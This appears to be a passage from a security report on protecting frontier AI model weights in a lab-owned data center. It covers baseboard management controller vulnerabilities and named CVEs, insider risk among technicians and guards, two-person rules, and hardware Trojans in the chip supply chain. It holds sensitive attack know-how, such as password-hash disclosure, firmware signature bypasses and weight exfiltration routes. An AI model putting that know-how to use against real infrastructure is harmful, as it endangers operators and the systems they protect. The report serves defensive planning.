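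AI labs' own security record gives little reason to think they would do better. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that a database belonging to the Chinese lab DeepSeek was open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys.

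None of the leaks of model weights that RAND counted came through a data center operator. Meta runs its own data centers, and its LLaMA model leaked in 2023 after the company sent copies to outside researchers. Mistral blamed its leak on an employee of a customer with early access.

None of these cases involves a lab in its first year of running a large site, so they can't show how well one would do. They do suggest that most attackers get in through logins, software and copies sent elsewhere, all of which an inexperienced operator can mishandle even in a building it owns. A competent cloud company will probably defend against such attackers better than a new site at first, but Microsoft's record shows that each provider's competence has to be checked.

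Ownership looks better if the attacker is the cloud company itself, or a government acting through it. The company's experience doesn't protect against this threat, because the skills it uses to run the cluster would also help it steal the weights. Habryka's argument relies on this threat and on the first meaning of "shrink", that one fewer organisation can read the weights. The case for Nitro relies on fewer people having access while the cloud company still runs the cluster. The argument from experience relies on better control over the people who keep their access.

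## Management controllers and the networks behind them

A lab that starts running its own cluster also takes charge of thousands of baseboard management controllers (BMCs) in its servers. Each is a small computer with its own processor, memory, storage, operating system and user accounts, and anyone who controls one can usually take over its server. The lab now holds the passwords, but it still depends on the companies that wrote the BMC software.

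### What a BMC can do

Administrators need a BMC most when a server has crashed or has no operating system yet, so the BMC has to work while the server is off. The security researcher HD Moore (2026) explains in *Lights Out* that the BMC draws on a separate auxiliary power supply. It starts before the server does and keeps running after the server shuts down, until somebody cuts the mains power.

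With one login, an administrator can switch the server on and off, see its screen, type on its keyboard and install new firmware. She can also attach "virtual media", a disk image that the server treats like a USB stick, and start the server from it. BMCs also collect readings of temperature, power draw and fan speed and, according to Guo and Tomlinson, can change the start-up firmware's settings.

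These powers are enough to stop or alter the work. Stealing weights is less direct, because a restart normally clears the server's memory and the copy on disk is usually encrypted. But someone who can change the start-up software can copy the weights when the lab next loads the model. Some BMCs can also read the memory of a running server. Researchers demonstrated this on HPE and Dell controllers in 2019, though Moore found this was harder on some other hardware, and the server's own settings can block it. Unless the lab has a defence such as attestation, which checks a server's software before releasing keys to it, anyone who controls the BMCs is in the TCB for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

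An intruder in a BMC is also hard to find and remove. Security software on the server can't inspect the BMC, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive an operating system reinstall and even a disk replacement.

### A routine firmware update

Suppose a server maker releases new BMC firmware to fix a flaw. An administrator downloads the file and compares its checksum with the one the maker published. From her console, she logs in to a management server, one of the few machines that can reach the separate management (out-of-band) network. Software on that server looks up the BMC's password, connects and uploads the file.

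The last steps happen on the board. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how a Supermicro BMC runs several checks on the uploaded file, most importantly of its digital signature. If the file passes, the BMC writes the new firmware to a memory chip on the board and runs it from then on.

The administrator is trusting several companies, because the company whose name is on the server often didn't write its firmware. AMI, an American firmware company, writes BMC software called MegaRAC, and The Stack lists Asus, Gigabyte, HPE and Lenovo among the makers whose servers contain it. A mistake at AMI can therefore affect labs that have never bought anything from it.

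The server maker adapts the code to its boards and typically holds the private key that signs updates. Anyone who stole that key could sign malicious firmware, and every board that relies on the key would accept the firmware.

Whoever holds the BMC's administrator password can install any file that passes the signature check. The software that stores and uses these passwords needs as much trust as the people who hold them. In July 2026, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Ironic, an open-source program for setting up physical servers, that let a user with permission to deploy a server also send commands directly to its BMC.

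The owner of the out-of-band network decides which machines can reach the BMC, and can get this wrong without noticing. Some boards give the BMC its own network port, while others let it share the server's. On a shared port, the BMC sits on the ordinary network, behind access rules written for the server. Moore recommends using only dedicated ports.

A thief could also remove weights through the management network, which IAPS lists among the possible routes. At one gigabit per second, a common speed for such networks, transferring a terabyte would take a little over two hours.

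### Network cards, switches and racks

A GPU cluster has other controllers besides its BMCs. Some providers manage their bare-metal servers through NVIDIA network cards called data processing units (DPUs). A DPU handles the server's network traffic and can also decrypt stored files for the server, in which case the weights pass through the card in readable form. A lab that runs its own site can take over the software that controls the DPUs, but NVIDIA still writes the firmware. One of these cards, the BlueField-3, was among the platforms on which Moore looked for ways to turn limited access into full control.

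The switches that connect the accelerators have controllers too, and central software controls which servers may communicate. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*, the security company Lava says these networks are often unencrypted and poorly monitored. On an unencrypted network, someone with administrator access to the switches may be able to copy readable fragments of the model as they pass between chips.

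InfiniBand, a fast network common in AI clusters, uses secret keys to protect its configuration and keep tenants apart. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) tested 25 providers in depth between April and July 2026 and found these keys missing or wrongly set at some of them. They also found open baseboard management controller (BMC) networks that exposed information about other customers. A lab that runs its own cluster alone has no other customers on it, but an intruder inside it could use the same gaps.

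Each rack also has controllers for its power and cooling. Moore's scan of the public internet found 875 power distribution units, which feed electricity to the servers in a rack. *Lights Out BMC Research*, from runZero, the network-security company Moore founded, lists Raritan power devices among the products with newly discovered flaws.

A power controller holds no weights, so on its own it is in the TCB only for availability. But if it shares a network with the BMCs, an intruder who breaks into the controller can attack the BMCs from there. Moore therefore advises giving each management device its own network segment where possible.

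### Documented flaws

The oldest of the well-known flaws is in IPMI, a common protocol for communicating with BMCs. A BMC that follows version 2.0, which dates from 2004, gives anyone who can reach it a password hash that they can use to guess the administrator's password. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) gives this flaw, CVE-2013-4786, a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The specification requires the behaviour, so a patch can't remove it. Operators have to switch IPMI off or restrict who can reach it.

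Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that Lava found 36,872 BMCs answering IPMI on the public internet in July, of which 24,650 gave out password hashes before login. Moore counted 24,129 in his own scan. Lava judged about a third of the passwords recoverable because they were common or followed a predictable factory format. Two of the exposed BMCs belonged to an American company that rents out bare-metal GPU servers, and both had passwords in the factory format. The company fixed the problem after Lava reported it.

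A frontier lab would be unlikely to put its BMCs on the public internet, so these totals are a poor measure of its risk. Moore's scan of 130,448 devices inside corporate networks is a better guide to what an intruder might find after getting in. Previously known flaws left 8.3% of them open to an attacker without a password, and the flaws Moore found raised this to 29.2%. But these devices were not in AI clusters, and a careful lab with new servers could do much better.

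The most serious flaw of 2025, CVE-2024-54085 in AMI's MegaRAC, became public on March 11. It had the maximum severity score of 10.0 and let an attacker create an administrator account without logging in. In its *July 2 Advisory*, Censys counted 4,110 devices on the internet that appeared to run MegaRAC, but could not tell which had the fixed version.

On June 25, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first BMC vulnerability on the list, according to *A Historic First* by Eclypsium, the company that discovered the flaw. The entry set a deadline of July 16 to apply the fix or stop using the product, according to NIST. Such deadlines bind US federal agencies, so a private lab has to set its own.

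Even an operator who installed every update immediately would have been vulnerable for a year on some Supermicro boards. In January 2025, Supermicro disclosed that some of its BMCs could accept tampered firmware as genuine. Researchers at the security company Binarly got around the fix and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Supermicro disclosed these problems in September as CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, but Binarly got around the fixes for those too. In January 2026, Supermicro finally released patches that Ivanov, who works at Binarly, could confirm as effective.

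Sources disagree about the severity of the two September flaws. The Hacker News (2025) reported scores of 6.6 and 6.4, which count as medium. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* gives the first one 7.2, and Supermicro also rates it as high. The scores are lower because an attacker needs a BMC administrator's rights or has to trick an administrator into installing malicious firmware. But this requirement does little to protect a lab against insiders, because an administrator could, in a few minutes, install firmware that remains after her access is revoked.

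Ivanov was still concerned because Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys and because, on one of the boards he examined, an intruder with full control of the BMC might be able to bypass the new checks.

The latest research suggests that many more flaws remain. Moore confirmed 123 in products from 31 vendors, and rated nine as critical and 14 as high. Most require a valid password, but in three vendors' software he found four ways to gain administrator access without one. On September 15, 2026, runZero disclosed critical flaws in the IPMI code of OpenBMC, a widely used open-source BMC system (todb, 2026, *Lights Out*). Moore's project used AI models heavily, processing 38 billion tokens (short chunks of text) in a month. As AI makes such searches cheaper, operators should expect more patches and less time to install them.

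None of these cases is known to have involved model weights, and most of the documented damage is to availability. For example, researchers in 2021 described iLOBleed, malware that hid in HPE's BMC firmware and could erase a server's disks. The danger to weights is inferred from what a BMC can do, though a thief who used one quietly would leave few traces.

### What passes to the lab

The table compares three arrangements. Hyperscalers are companies, such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, that run their own very large data centers. Some write their own BMC firmware. "Commodity" servers are standard models from makers such as Dell and Supermicro.

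| Task | Neocloud with commodity servers | Hyperscaler with its own firmware | Lab running commodity servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing BMC firmware | Firmware company or server maker | Hyperscaler, often on an open-source base | Firmware company or server maker |
| Signing updates | Server maker | Hyperscaler | Server maker |
| Holding BMC passwords | Neocloud | Hyperscaler | Lab |
| Separating the management network | Neocloud | Hyperscaler | Lab |
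| Deciding when to patch | Neocloud, once a fix exists | Hyperscaler | Lab, once a fix exists |
| Keeping management logs | Neocloud | Hyperscaler | Lab |

The lab gains most from controlling the passwords, because an attacker needs one to exploit most of the flaws Moore found. The lab has to replace the factory passwords when the servers arrive, give each BMC its own username and password, and withdraw access when people leave. Moore found 694 HPE servers in service at 84 organisations that still had their factory passwords.

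The lab can also design the management network itself and limit which machines reach the BMCs. It can stop servers from reconfiguring their own BMCs, which some models allow without a password. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a customer with full access to a rented server may be able to tamper with its start-up firmware. A lab that buys new machines and never rents them out avoids this risk.

Control over patching is a limited benefit of owning the data center. The lab no longer has to wait for a provider to schedule an update, but it still has to wait for the vendor to write one, and installing it may interrupt a training run. Vendors also tell some operators about flaws before disclosing them publicly. Nanos and colleagues advise neoclouds to join NVIDIA's early-notification programme, and a lab that runs its own data center would need to arrange similar access.

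Logging BMC activity matters because the server's own security tools don't record it. At a rented site, the provider keeps the records of who logged in to which controller and what firmware they installed. A lab that runs its own site can collect these records and send them to a team that has no BMC passwords, but it has to assign someone the job. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) warns against leaving BMC security in a gap where neither the infrastructure team nor the security team takes responsibility for it.

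A lab may be able to get some of this control without owning anything. Nanos and colleagues report that frontier labs rent bare-metal clusters and generally allow the neocloud's staff only read-only access. If that limit also applies to the BMCs, those labs already control the most important part of the management layer by contract. The provider would still control the building and probably the management network.

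### When the operator writes its own firmware

A lab that leaves a hyperscaler for its own commodity servers may have to trust more outside code. Facebook's engineers created OpenBMC in 2014 because they wanted firmware they could change themselves, and Moore notes that it now runs on hyperscalers' machines. These companies also employ people to look for flaws, and in 2021 Google's security researchers found one in OpenBMC with a severity score of 10.0. A commodity server may instead contain code from a firmware company and a server maker, and a new lab is unlikely to have the staff to audit either.

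Some suppliers audit the firmware. NVIDIA's security team examined widely used BMC firmware, found 18 flaws and built nine working attacks to judge how serious the flaws were. The audit helps every customer who installs the fixes, but it also shows how much the firmware's developers had missed.

The number of outside companies matters less than what each could do alone. A hyperscaler that writes the firmware, signs it, holds the passwords and runs the network could misuse any BMC in its data centers without help. A firmware company whose code runs at the lab's own site normally has no password and no connection to the management network. It could still hide code that damages servers or interferes with training, so it is in the TCB for integrity and availability. To steal the weights, it would also need a way to get them out, and the lab controls the network. If the lab keeps that network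 closed, it can run more outside code on its servers and still have fewer outsiders who could steal the weights alone.

This argument doesn't apply to accidental flaws, which a third party may find and exploit. The hyperscaler's code may well be safer against such flaws, particularly in the lab's first years as an operator. A lab moving from a neocloud loses much less, because neoclouds mostly use the same commodity servers that the lab would buy.

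A lab could also maintain its own version of OpenBMC. Cloudflare chose to replace its vendors' firmware this way, expecting faster patches, finer control over credentials, and encryption certificates that it managed itself. But Eclypsium's *OpenBMC Security in Practice* warns that companies' modified versions make it hard to track which flaws affect which machines. For example, TechSpot reports that some of the 2026 flaws affect both OpenBMC and NVIDIA systems derived from it. A lab with its own version would need engineers to check every such disclosure against its code, and those engineers would join the TCB.

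## Technicians, guards and contractors inside the building

An administrator can restart or reprogram a server remotely through its baseboard management controller (BMC), but somebody has to be in the building to replace a burnt-out accelerator or a broken cable. A lab that owns its data center can choose who does this work, but some of those people will still handle machines that hold readable weights.

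### Who enters, and why

Technicians come most often, because they repair the servers. At a rented site they usually work for the operator or the landlord. Many facilities also sell "remote hands", a service in which their technicians do physical work on a customer's machines on request. Hardware makers send field engineers to diagnose difficult faults and replace parts under warranty. Electricians and cooling contractors service the batteries, pumps and pipes. In a liquid-cooled hall, the pipes run right up to the accelerators. Guards control the doors, and cleaners go into most rooms.

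Operators usually sort technicians, guards and contractors by how far into the building they may go. *Security Management*, a policy from the Indian data center company RackBank, gives each category of person access to certain zones and calls for someone to accompany or monitor visitors in restricted areas. Monitoring could mean a camera, which may not show what a visitor has plugged in behind a rack.

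The table shows what one malicious person could do alone, assuming that none of them has a login.

| Who | Why they enter | What one of them could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians and remote hands | Replace servers, accelerators, drives and cables | Stop the work; with the right skills and tools, read or alter the weights |
| Vendor field engineers | Diagnose faults and fit new parts | The same, with equipment they bring themselves |
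| Electrical and cooling contractors | Service batteries, pumps and pipes | Stop the work; more if they can reach the racks unwatched |
| Guards | Control the doors and watch the cameras | Enter a hall, or let an accomplice in |
| Cleaners | Clean halls and offices | Little under escort; otherwise, plant a device near a rack |

A technician without a login would need to attack the hardware physically to read a running model, such as by tapping a cable between accelerators or installing a modified card in a server.

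### How often hardware fails

Meta's training records indicate how often hardware breaks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or nearly eight a day. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, and hardware again caused 78%. GPU memory was the most frequent cause.

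Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, while *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of about 30 minutes. If the failure rate on 32,000 GPUs grew in proportion to the number of servers, with eight GPUs per server, there would be a failure every 50 minutes.

Many interruptions don't require a repair. *Leto* (2026) cites a report on 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting resolved 73%.

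At Meta's measured rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers would have roughly 29 interruptions a day. Restarts would resolve between 23% and 73% of them, leaving 8 to 22 for someone to investigate, though some of those would be software bugs. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month on its AI clusters. If IBM counted servers, that would mean a similar 8 to 21 broken servers a day here. With a failure every 18 minutes, the first estimate would nearly triple.

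Cables add to the technicians' work. According to a Google speaker's figures, reported by Converge Digest, a typical cluster of the company's TPUv4 chips has about a million optical links, so even a daily failure rate of 0.004% would mean 40 failed links a day.

New clusters probably need the most repair visits. The phone maker vivo cut the daily hardware failure rate of its own cluster from 2% to 0.1%, partly by tackling recurring faults, according to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025). Repairs can also take longer on new types of chip, often several days according to *SIGMA* (2025). A lab that opens its own site would therefore have the most people going in and out while its staff and procedures were still new.

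Frequent repairs also make sabotage harder to notice, because nobody is surprised to see an open server. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers that had corrupted the training calculations, and finding the causes took several hours to several days. In one case, a faulty server abruptly changed 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters. These faults were accidental, but a technician who deliberately damaged a server might cause similar errors, and the lab would probably mistake them for ordinary hardware faults.

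However, most broken servers don't need immediate repair. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes software that removes suspect machines from a training job and replaces them with spares that have already passed checks. It may remove a few healthy servers too, because finding the exact fault would hold up the job.

A lab could use such software to keep people out of the halls. Suppose 20 servers break each day at the 12,500-server site, and technicians enter only once a week. At most 140 servers would be out of use at a time, or about 1% of the total. With 60 failures a day, the maximum would be 420, or just over 3%. The halls would normally be empty six days a week, and anyone who appeared there would attract attention. A failed switch or cooling pump might still require an urgent visit.

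### What the owner controls

In its own building, the lab decides whom to hire, how thoroughly to vet them, who needs an escort, what the cameras cover and when to cancel someone's access card. At a rented site, it can only negotiate these terms with the operator and rely on the operator to carry them out.

Owning the building also keeps out other tenants. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) warns that American and Chinese companies lease space in the same buildings, where an attacker could walk in and plant a spying device near another company's machines. A lab can also avoid this danger by leasing the whole building.

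The owner's own employees may not be able to do every repair. Many of the failures in IBM's clusters required repair by the vendor. Owners also commonly outsource guarding, cleaning and plant maintenance. Anthropic (2025) expected the sites it is building with Fluidstack to create about 800 permanent jobs, but did not specify how many would be with Anthropic, Fluidstack or contractors.

Outsourcing the technicians can undo part of what the lab gained by leaving a cloud provider, because the lab would again depend on an outside organisation. The contractor's management could order a technician to tamper with a server. The lab could reduce this risk by pairing each contractor with one of its own employees, since no outside company could then give orders to both.

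### The odds that someone is compromised

Suppose each person who can enter the halls has a 0.1% chance of working for an attacker in a given year, whether for money or under threat. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* people is compromised is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, or about 9.5% for 100 people and 92% for 2,500. The table shows how much three kinds of precaution would help. For the two-person rule, it gives the chance that two compromised people could enter together.

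| Arrangement | 100 people | 2,500 people |
|---|---|---|
| No extra precautions | 9.5% | 92% |
| Better vetting halves each person's risk | 4.9% | 71% |
| One-fifth as many people (20 or 500) | 2.0% | 39% |
| Two-person rule, anyone can pair up | 0.5% | 71% |
| Two-person rule, fixed pairs | 0.005% | 0.12% |

In a small team, halving each person's risk of being compromised helps about as much as halving the number of people. Even with better vetting, a group of 2,500 people more likely than not includes someone who is compromised.

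The value of a two-person rule depends heavily on how the lab forms the pairs. If any two of 2,500 people could work together, an attacker would probably control at least two of them. The 71% chance is an upper bound because those two would still have to get onto the same shift, though the attacker could tell them to arrange it. With fixed pairs, the attacker would have to control both members of the same pair.

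NIST suggests rotating the people who approve sensitive actions together, because partners might collude. Thiergart and colleagues quote this guidance in their SL5 draft. People who always work together may also stop checking each other. A lab could guard against both problems by assigning partners at random shortly before each shift, which would give two spies already on staff little chance to arrange to be paired.

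It is doubtful that staff are compromised independently of one another. A careless vetting company may pass several bad candidates, and a spy can recruit a colleague or recommend a friend for a job. Suppose that when one member of a fixed pair is compromised, the other has a 10% chance of being compromised too. The chance that both members of at least one pair are compromised then rises about a hundredfold, to 0.5% for 100 people and 12% for 2,500. Such links can also make the figures without a two-person rule too high. In the extreme case, where a single cause compromises either everyone or no one, the chance of at least one spy is 0.1% however many people work there, and a two-person rule gives no protection.

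To steal the weights, a spy in the building would also have to reach them in readable form and get them out. The formula is most useful for comparing precautions.

Little public evidence is available to replace the assumed 0.1%. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes sophisticated insiders among the threats to sites that train frontier models. In a survey cited in the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centers, up from 40% in 2024. But the survey measures concern, and there seem to be few documented cases involving facility staff or contractors.

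*ITAD employee admits to stealing and reselling devices* (Staub, 2025) reports that a driver for the disposal company Wisetek pleaded guilty to stealing devices during jobs in 2023, including sensitive ones from the US government. A lab that destroys its old disks on site avoids relying on such a driver. Thieves also take equipment before it arrives. Fortune (2026) reports that investigators near Chicago recovered $1.3 million worth of data center equipment. In the best-known AI theft case, which the U.S. Department of Justice prosecuted, a Google engineer stole documents by downloading them.

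None of these people took weights from a running server. That is only weak evidence that the danger is small, because a company might never notice such a theft and would have little reason to publicise it.

### The SL5 draft's rules on people

Thiergart and colleagues assign every position to one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for people entrusted with the weights. All hardware on the protected network must sit in "Red Zones", shielded rooms with interlocking double doors that stop one person from slipping in behind another. People cleared to SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone unescorted, but two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors' engineers, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the site must log everything they do.

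If these rules require two people to be there day and night, rather than only when someone has work to do, each Red Zone needs at least nine full-time employees on 40-hour weeks, before covering for holidays and sick leave. Escorting vendors would take more of their time. A small site might therefore need more people with top-level access than its repairs alone would require.

Applicants at every level fill in a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances. But the lab can check the answers only against sources that private companies may lawfully use. For SenL-4 and SenL-5, the lab also interviews applicants and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. SenL-3 staff must report foreign contacts, SenL-4 staff must give notice of travel, and SenL-5 staff accept restrictions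 that continue after they leave.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough against the most capable nation-states. They suggest that labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. They are unsure how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, and how closely employers can monitor staff in US states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later working version of the vetting rule, offers two paths. A formal partnership with the government would give the strongest assurance but might depend on new legislation. Labs could adopt the five private levels without the government, though they would benefit greatly from its information.

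Owning the building doesn't solve the problem of vetting the people who work inside it, because a lab has no more legal power to investigate them than a private landlord has. A cloud company that already runs classified sites may have more government-cleared staff than the lab does.

Private organisations sometimes run strict personnel programmes. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) covers the people who manage the master key that protects the internet's domain name system, and lists a two-person rule among its security concepts. But these operators use the key in ceremonies only a few times a year, while a large AI site needs repairs every day.

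### Designs that need fewer people

A lab can also design a data center so that people rarely have to enter. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) set out to protect an AI data center from state attackers and removed every step and feature they considered unnecessary. Their design has minimal on-site staff, tight limits on what comes into the building, custom equipment, fixed software and no networking. They accepted that the service would be slow to respond and sometimes unavailable.

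RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites for running finished models, with fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND thinks they could be built today with proven technology, but that the restrictions make them unsuitable for most uses. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Training would be harder under these restrictions because developers keep changing the software. In three months of ByteDance records, Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 restarts to adjust code or data, which made up 17.3% of all incidents.

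Robots could take over some repairs. Microsoft researchers envision software that directs robots to repair cloud hardware, mainly to shorten outages. Meta is testing robots that swap network cables, restart servers and reseat parts, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). They are still slower than technicians, and tbreak reports that they need staff to let them through doors and lead them between buildings. One worker thought a robot that reliably swapped cables could take over up to 80% of some workloads.

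Unusual faults would still require people. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers sites in space, where every visit is extremely expensive. Robots would do the routine maintenance, but people might still be worth sending for problems such as bent connectors, puzzling fluid leaks and broken robots.

Replacing guards with robots does less to protect the weights, because a guard who stays outside the data halls could not have read them. Fortune (2026) describes robot dogs, priced at $175,000 to $300,000, that patrol data centers.

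Replacing a technician with a repair robot removes the technician from the TCB but adds the robot's software, the company that updates it and anyone who can steer the robot remotely. An attacker who took control of the robot could unplug cables or pull out parts without entering the building.

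## Chip vendors, server makers and construction firms

A lab that owns its data center and employs everyone inside it can still run its models on other companies' chips, in a building that other companies built. Those companies do most of their work before anyone switches on the first machine. Owning the site doesn't remove them from the trusted computing base (TCB), but it gives the lab more say over which companies it uses and what they deliver.

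### An accelerator's route to the rack

Designing chips like NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators takes a year or more, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Engineers design some of the circuits and license others ready-made. Software then turns the description of these circuits into a physical layout for the chip. A malicious engineer, circuit vendor or software supplier could add a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit that typically stays dormant until a rare signal triggers it.

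*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a NIST white paper by Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), describes designers as the most dangerous source of Trojans because they know the chip well enough to choose a trigger that tests will almost never activate. On a scale of relative severity, a conspiracy of designers, manufacturers and the integrators who combine the circuits scores 10. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturers and to 6 without the designers.

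A Trojan in an accelerator could reach the weights, which are readable while the chip computes, but it would also have to get them out. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a circuit that secretly leaks weights from wireless devices, and tested it with four AI models. Data center accelerators have no radio, so a Trojan in one would probably have to hide the data in network traffic or disable a protection so that an accomplice could read the weights.

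Sabotage is easier than theft because the attacker doesn't have to get anything out of the building. *FINN-Tro* (2026) describes a Trojan inserted while software converts a neural network into a chip design. The Trojan made the network less accurate without changing the original model or its weights, and the design tools' checks didn't detect it. The test used a small development board, which is far simpler than a Blackwell chip.

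Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC makes Blackwell wafers at its plant near Phoenix, Arizona. Rekhi and colleagues expect a manufacturer's Trojan to be easier to find, because the manufacturer has to fit extra circuits into a finished layout. But *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can insert a Trojan without adding circuits. Chips consist largely of standard cells, which are small ready-made blocks of logic. Some pairs of cells look the same under an electron microscope but give opposite outputs, so an attacker can swap one for the other. One person with access to the design files could do this, at the factory or while the files are in transit to it. In a small processor core, the researchers used such swaps to build a backdoor that gives an attacker higher privileges.

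Microscopes can catch many changes to a chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes how a team in 2023 compared images of four chips with altered plans and found 37 of 40 differences. All three misses were on the most advanced chip, from the 28-nanometre generation. Dorschel and colleagues later found that the smallest generation also had the most lookalike cells, so better microscopes may not solve the problem. Neither team tested the much newer 4-nanometre class, which includes Blackwell.

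A lab could hardly carry out this inspection itself, because the process destroys the chip and requires the original layout, which chip designers guard closely. The lab has to rely on NVIDIA to check TSMC's work. As a remedy, Dorschel and colleagues recommend avoiding lookalike cells in the design, which only NVIDIA can do.

The chips travel about 7,000 miles from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. There, TSMC mounts two processor dies with eight stacks of memory from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron factories in Asia. A packaging company can't change the circuits inside a finished die, but it might add a component that monitors traffic between the processor and memory, though an X-ray could reveal it. Rekhi and colleagues also call testing a critical stage, because a corrupt tester could let a bad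 chip through.

Manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron then assemble the processors into trays, servers and racks. Without needing a chip factory, someone on the assembly line could solder on an extra part, swap a network card or install altered firmware on the server's baseboard management controller (BMC). The lab can look for such changes by comparing boards with a known good one and checking the firmware's signature. IAPS warns that attackers could also tamper with cables, cooling and power equipment before installation, and considers Chinese-made components especially risky.

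### The disputed Supermicro story

The best-known report of tampering at this stage is probably wrong. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the Chinese military had hidden tiny chips on motherboards from Supermicro, an American server maker, during manufacture in China (Meyer 2018, *China’s Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*). Bloomberg said the victims included almost 30 American companies, among them Apple and Amazon.

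Supermicro, Apple, Amazon and the US National Security Agency all denied Bloomberg's story. In December 2018, Supermicro told customers that an outside firm had found no malicious hardware in its current or older motherboards, according to a Reuters report quoted in iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018). Bloomberg never retracted the story and published a sequel in 2021. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, objected that the sequel relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources, and that none of the alleged chips had turned up in public.

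In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (Schneier on Security, 2018), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that spies could plausibly have put chips on motherboards, but he did not believe they had. If they had done it in large numbers, he argued, somebody would have published a photograph of one of the chips. He also thought there were easier and less obvious ways to plant a backdoor.

Schneier's first argument doesn't apply to an attack on a few selected machines. Firmware Security's *Bloomberg* (2018) quotes the original article's distinction between "seeding", which means making changes during manufacture, and "interdiction", which means altering equipment on its way to the customer. There is firmer evidence of spies altering office equipment. According to a congressional document published by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States discovered in 1984 that typewriters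 shipped unsecured to its Moscow embassy had been bugged and had been transmitting intelligence for years.

### Why inspection has a limit

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why even a careful inspector can miss a backdoor. He described an attack on the compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into instructions a machine can run.

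Thompson first changed the compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a secret password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated a new version of itself. After translating this altered source once, he could delete the changes from it. The source code of both programs then looked clean, but every new compiler still contained the backdoor.

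In "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that deliberately planted bugs are harder to detect in lower-level code, and that a well-installed one in a processor's microcode, its built-in instructions, would be almost impossible to find.

David A. Wheeler later worked out a way to detect hidden code in a compiler. An inspector translates the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to translate the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler. If they match exactly, the suspect compiler contains nothing that isn't in its source, unless both compilers contain the same hidden code. A lab can't do this with a Blackwell chip because it has neither the design nor a second factory that could make an identical copy.

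An alternative is to arrange the system so that no single vendor can compromise it. For links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series from different makers, so that a flaw or backdoor in one doesn't expose the traffic. This doesn't work for accelerators, because every accelerator has to handle unencrypted weights. A lab that runs the same model on both NVIDIA's and Google's chips is less likely to run short of hardware, but it must trust two chip designers instead of one.

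NVIDIA is a particular concern because it sells network cards and switches as well as accelerators. A company that makes only accelerators could reach the weights but might struggle to send them out of a closed network, while one that also makes the network equipment comes closer to being able to expose them on its own.

### What an owner can do when the hardware arrives

A lab that buys its own hardware can reject a supplier, decide which machines to inspect, and control what happens to them between the factory and the rack. At a rented site, the operator usually does all this. Thiergart and colleagues recommend testing a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that the security features work. They also recommend inspecting critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards.

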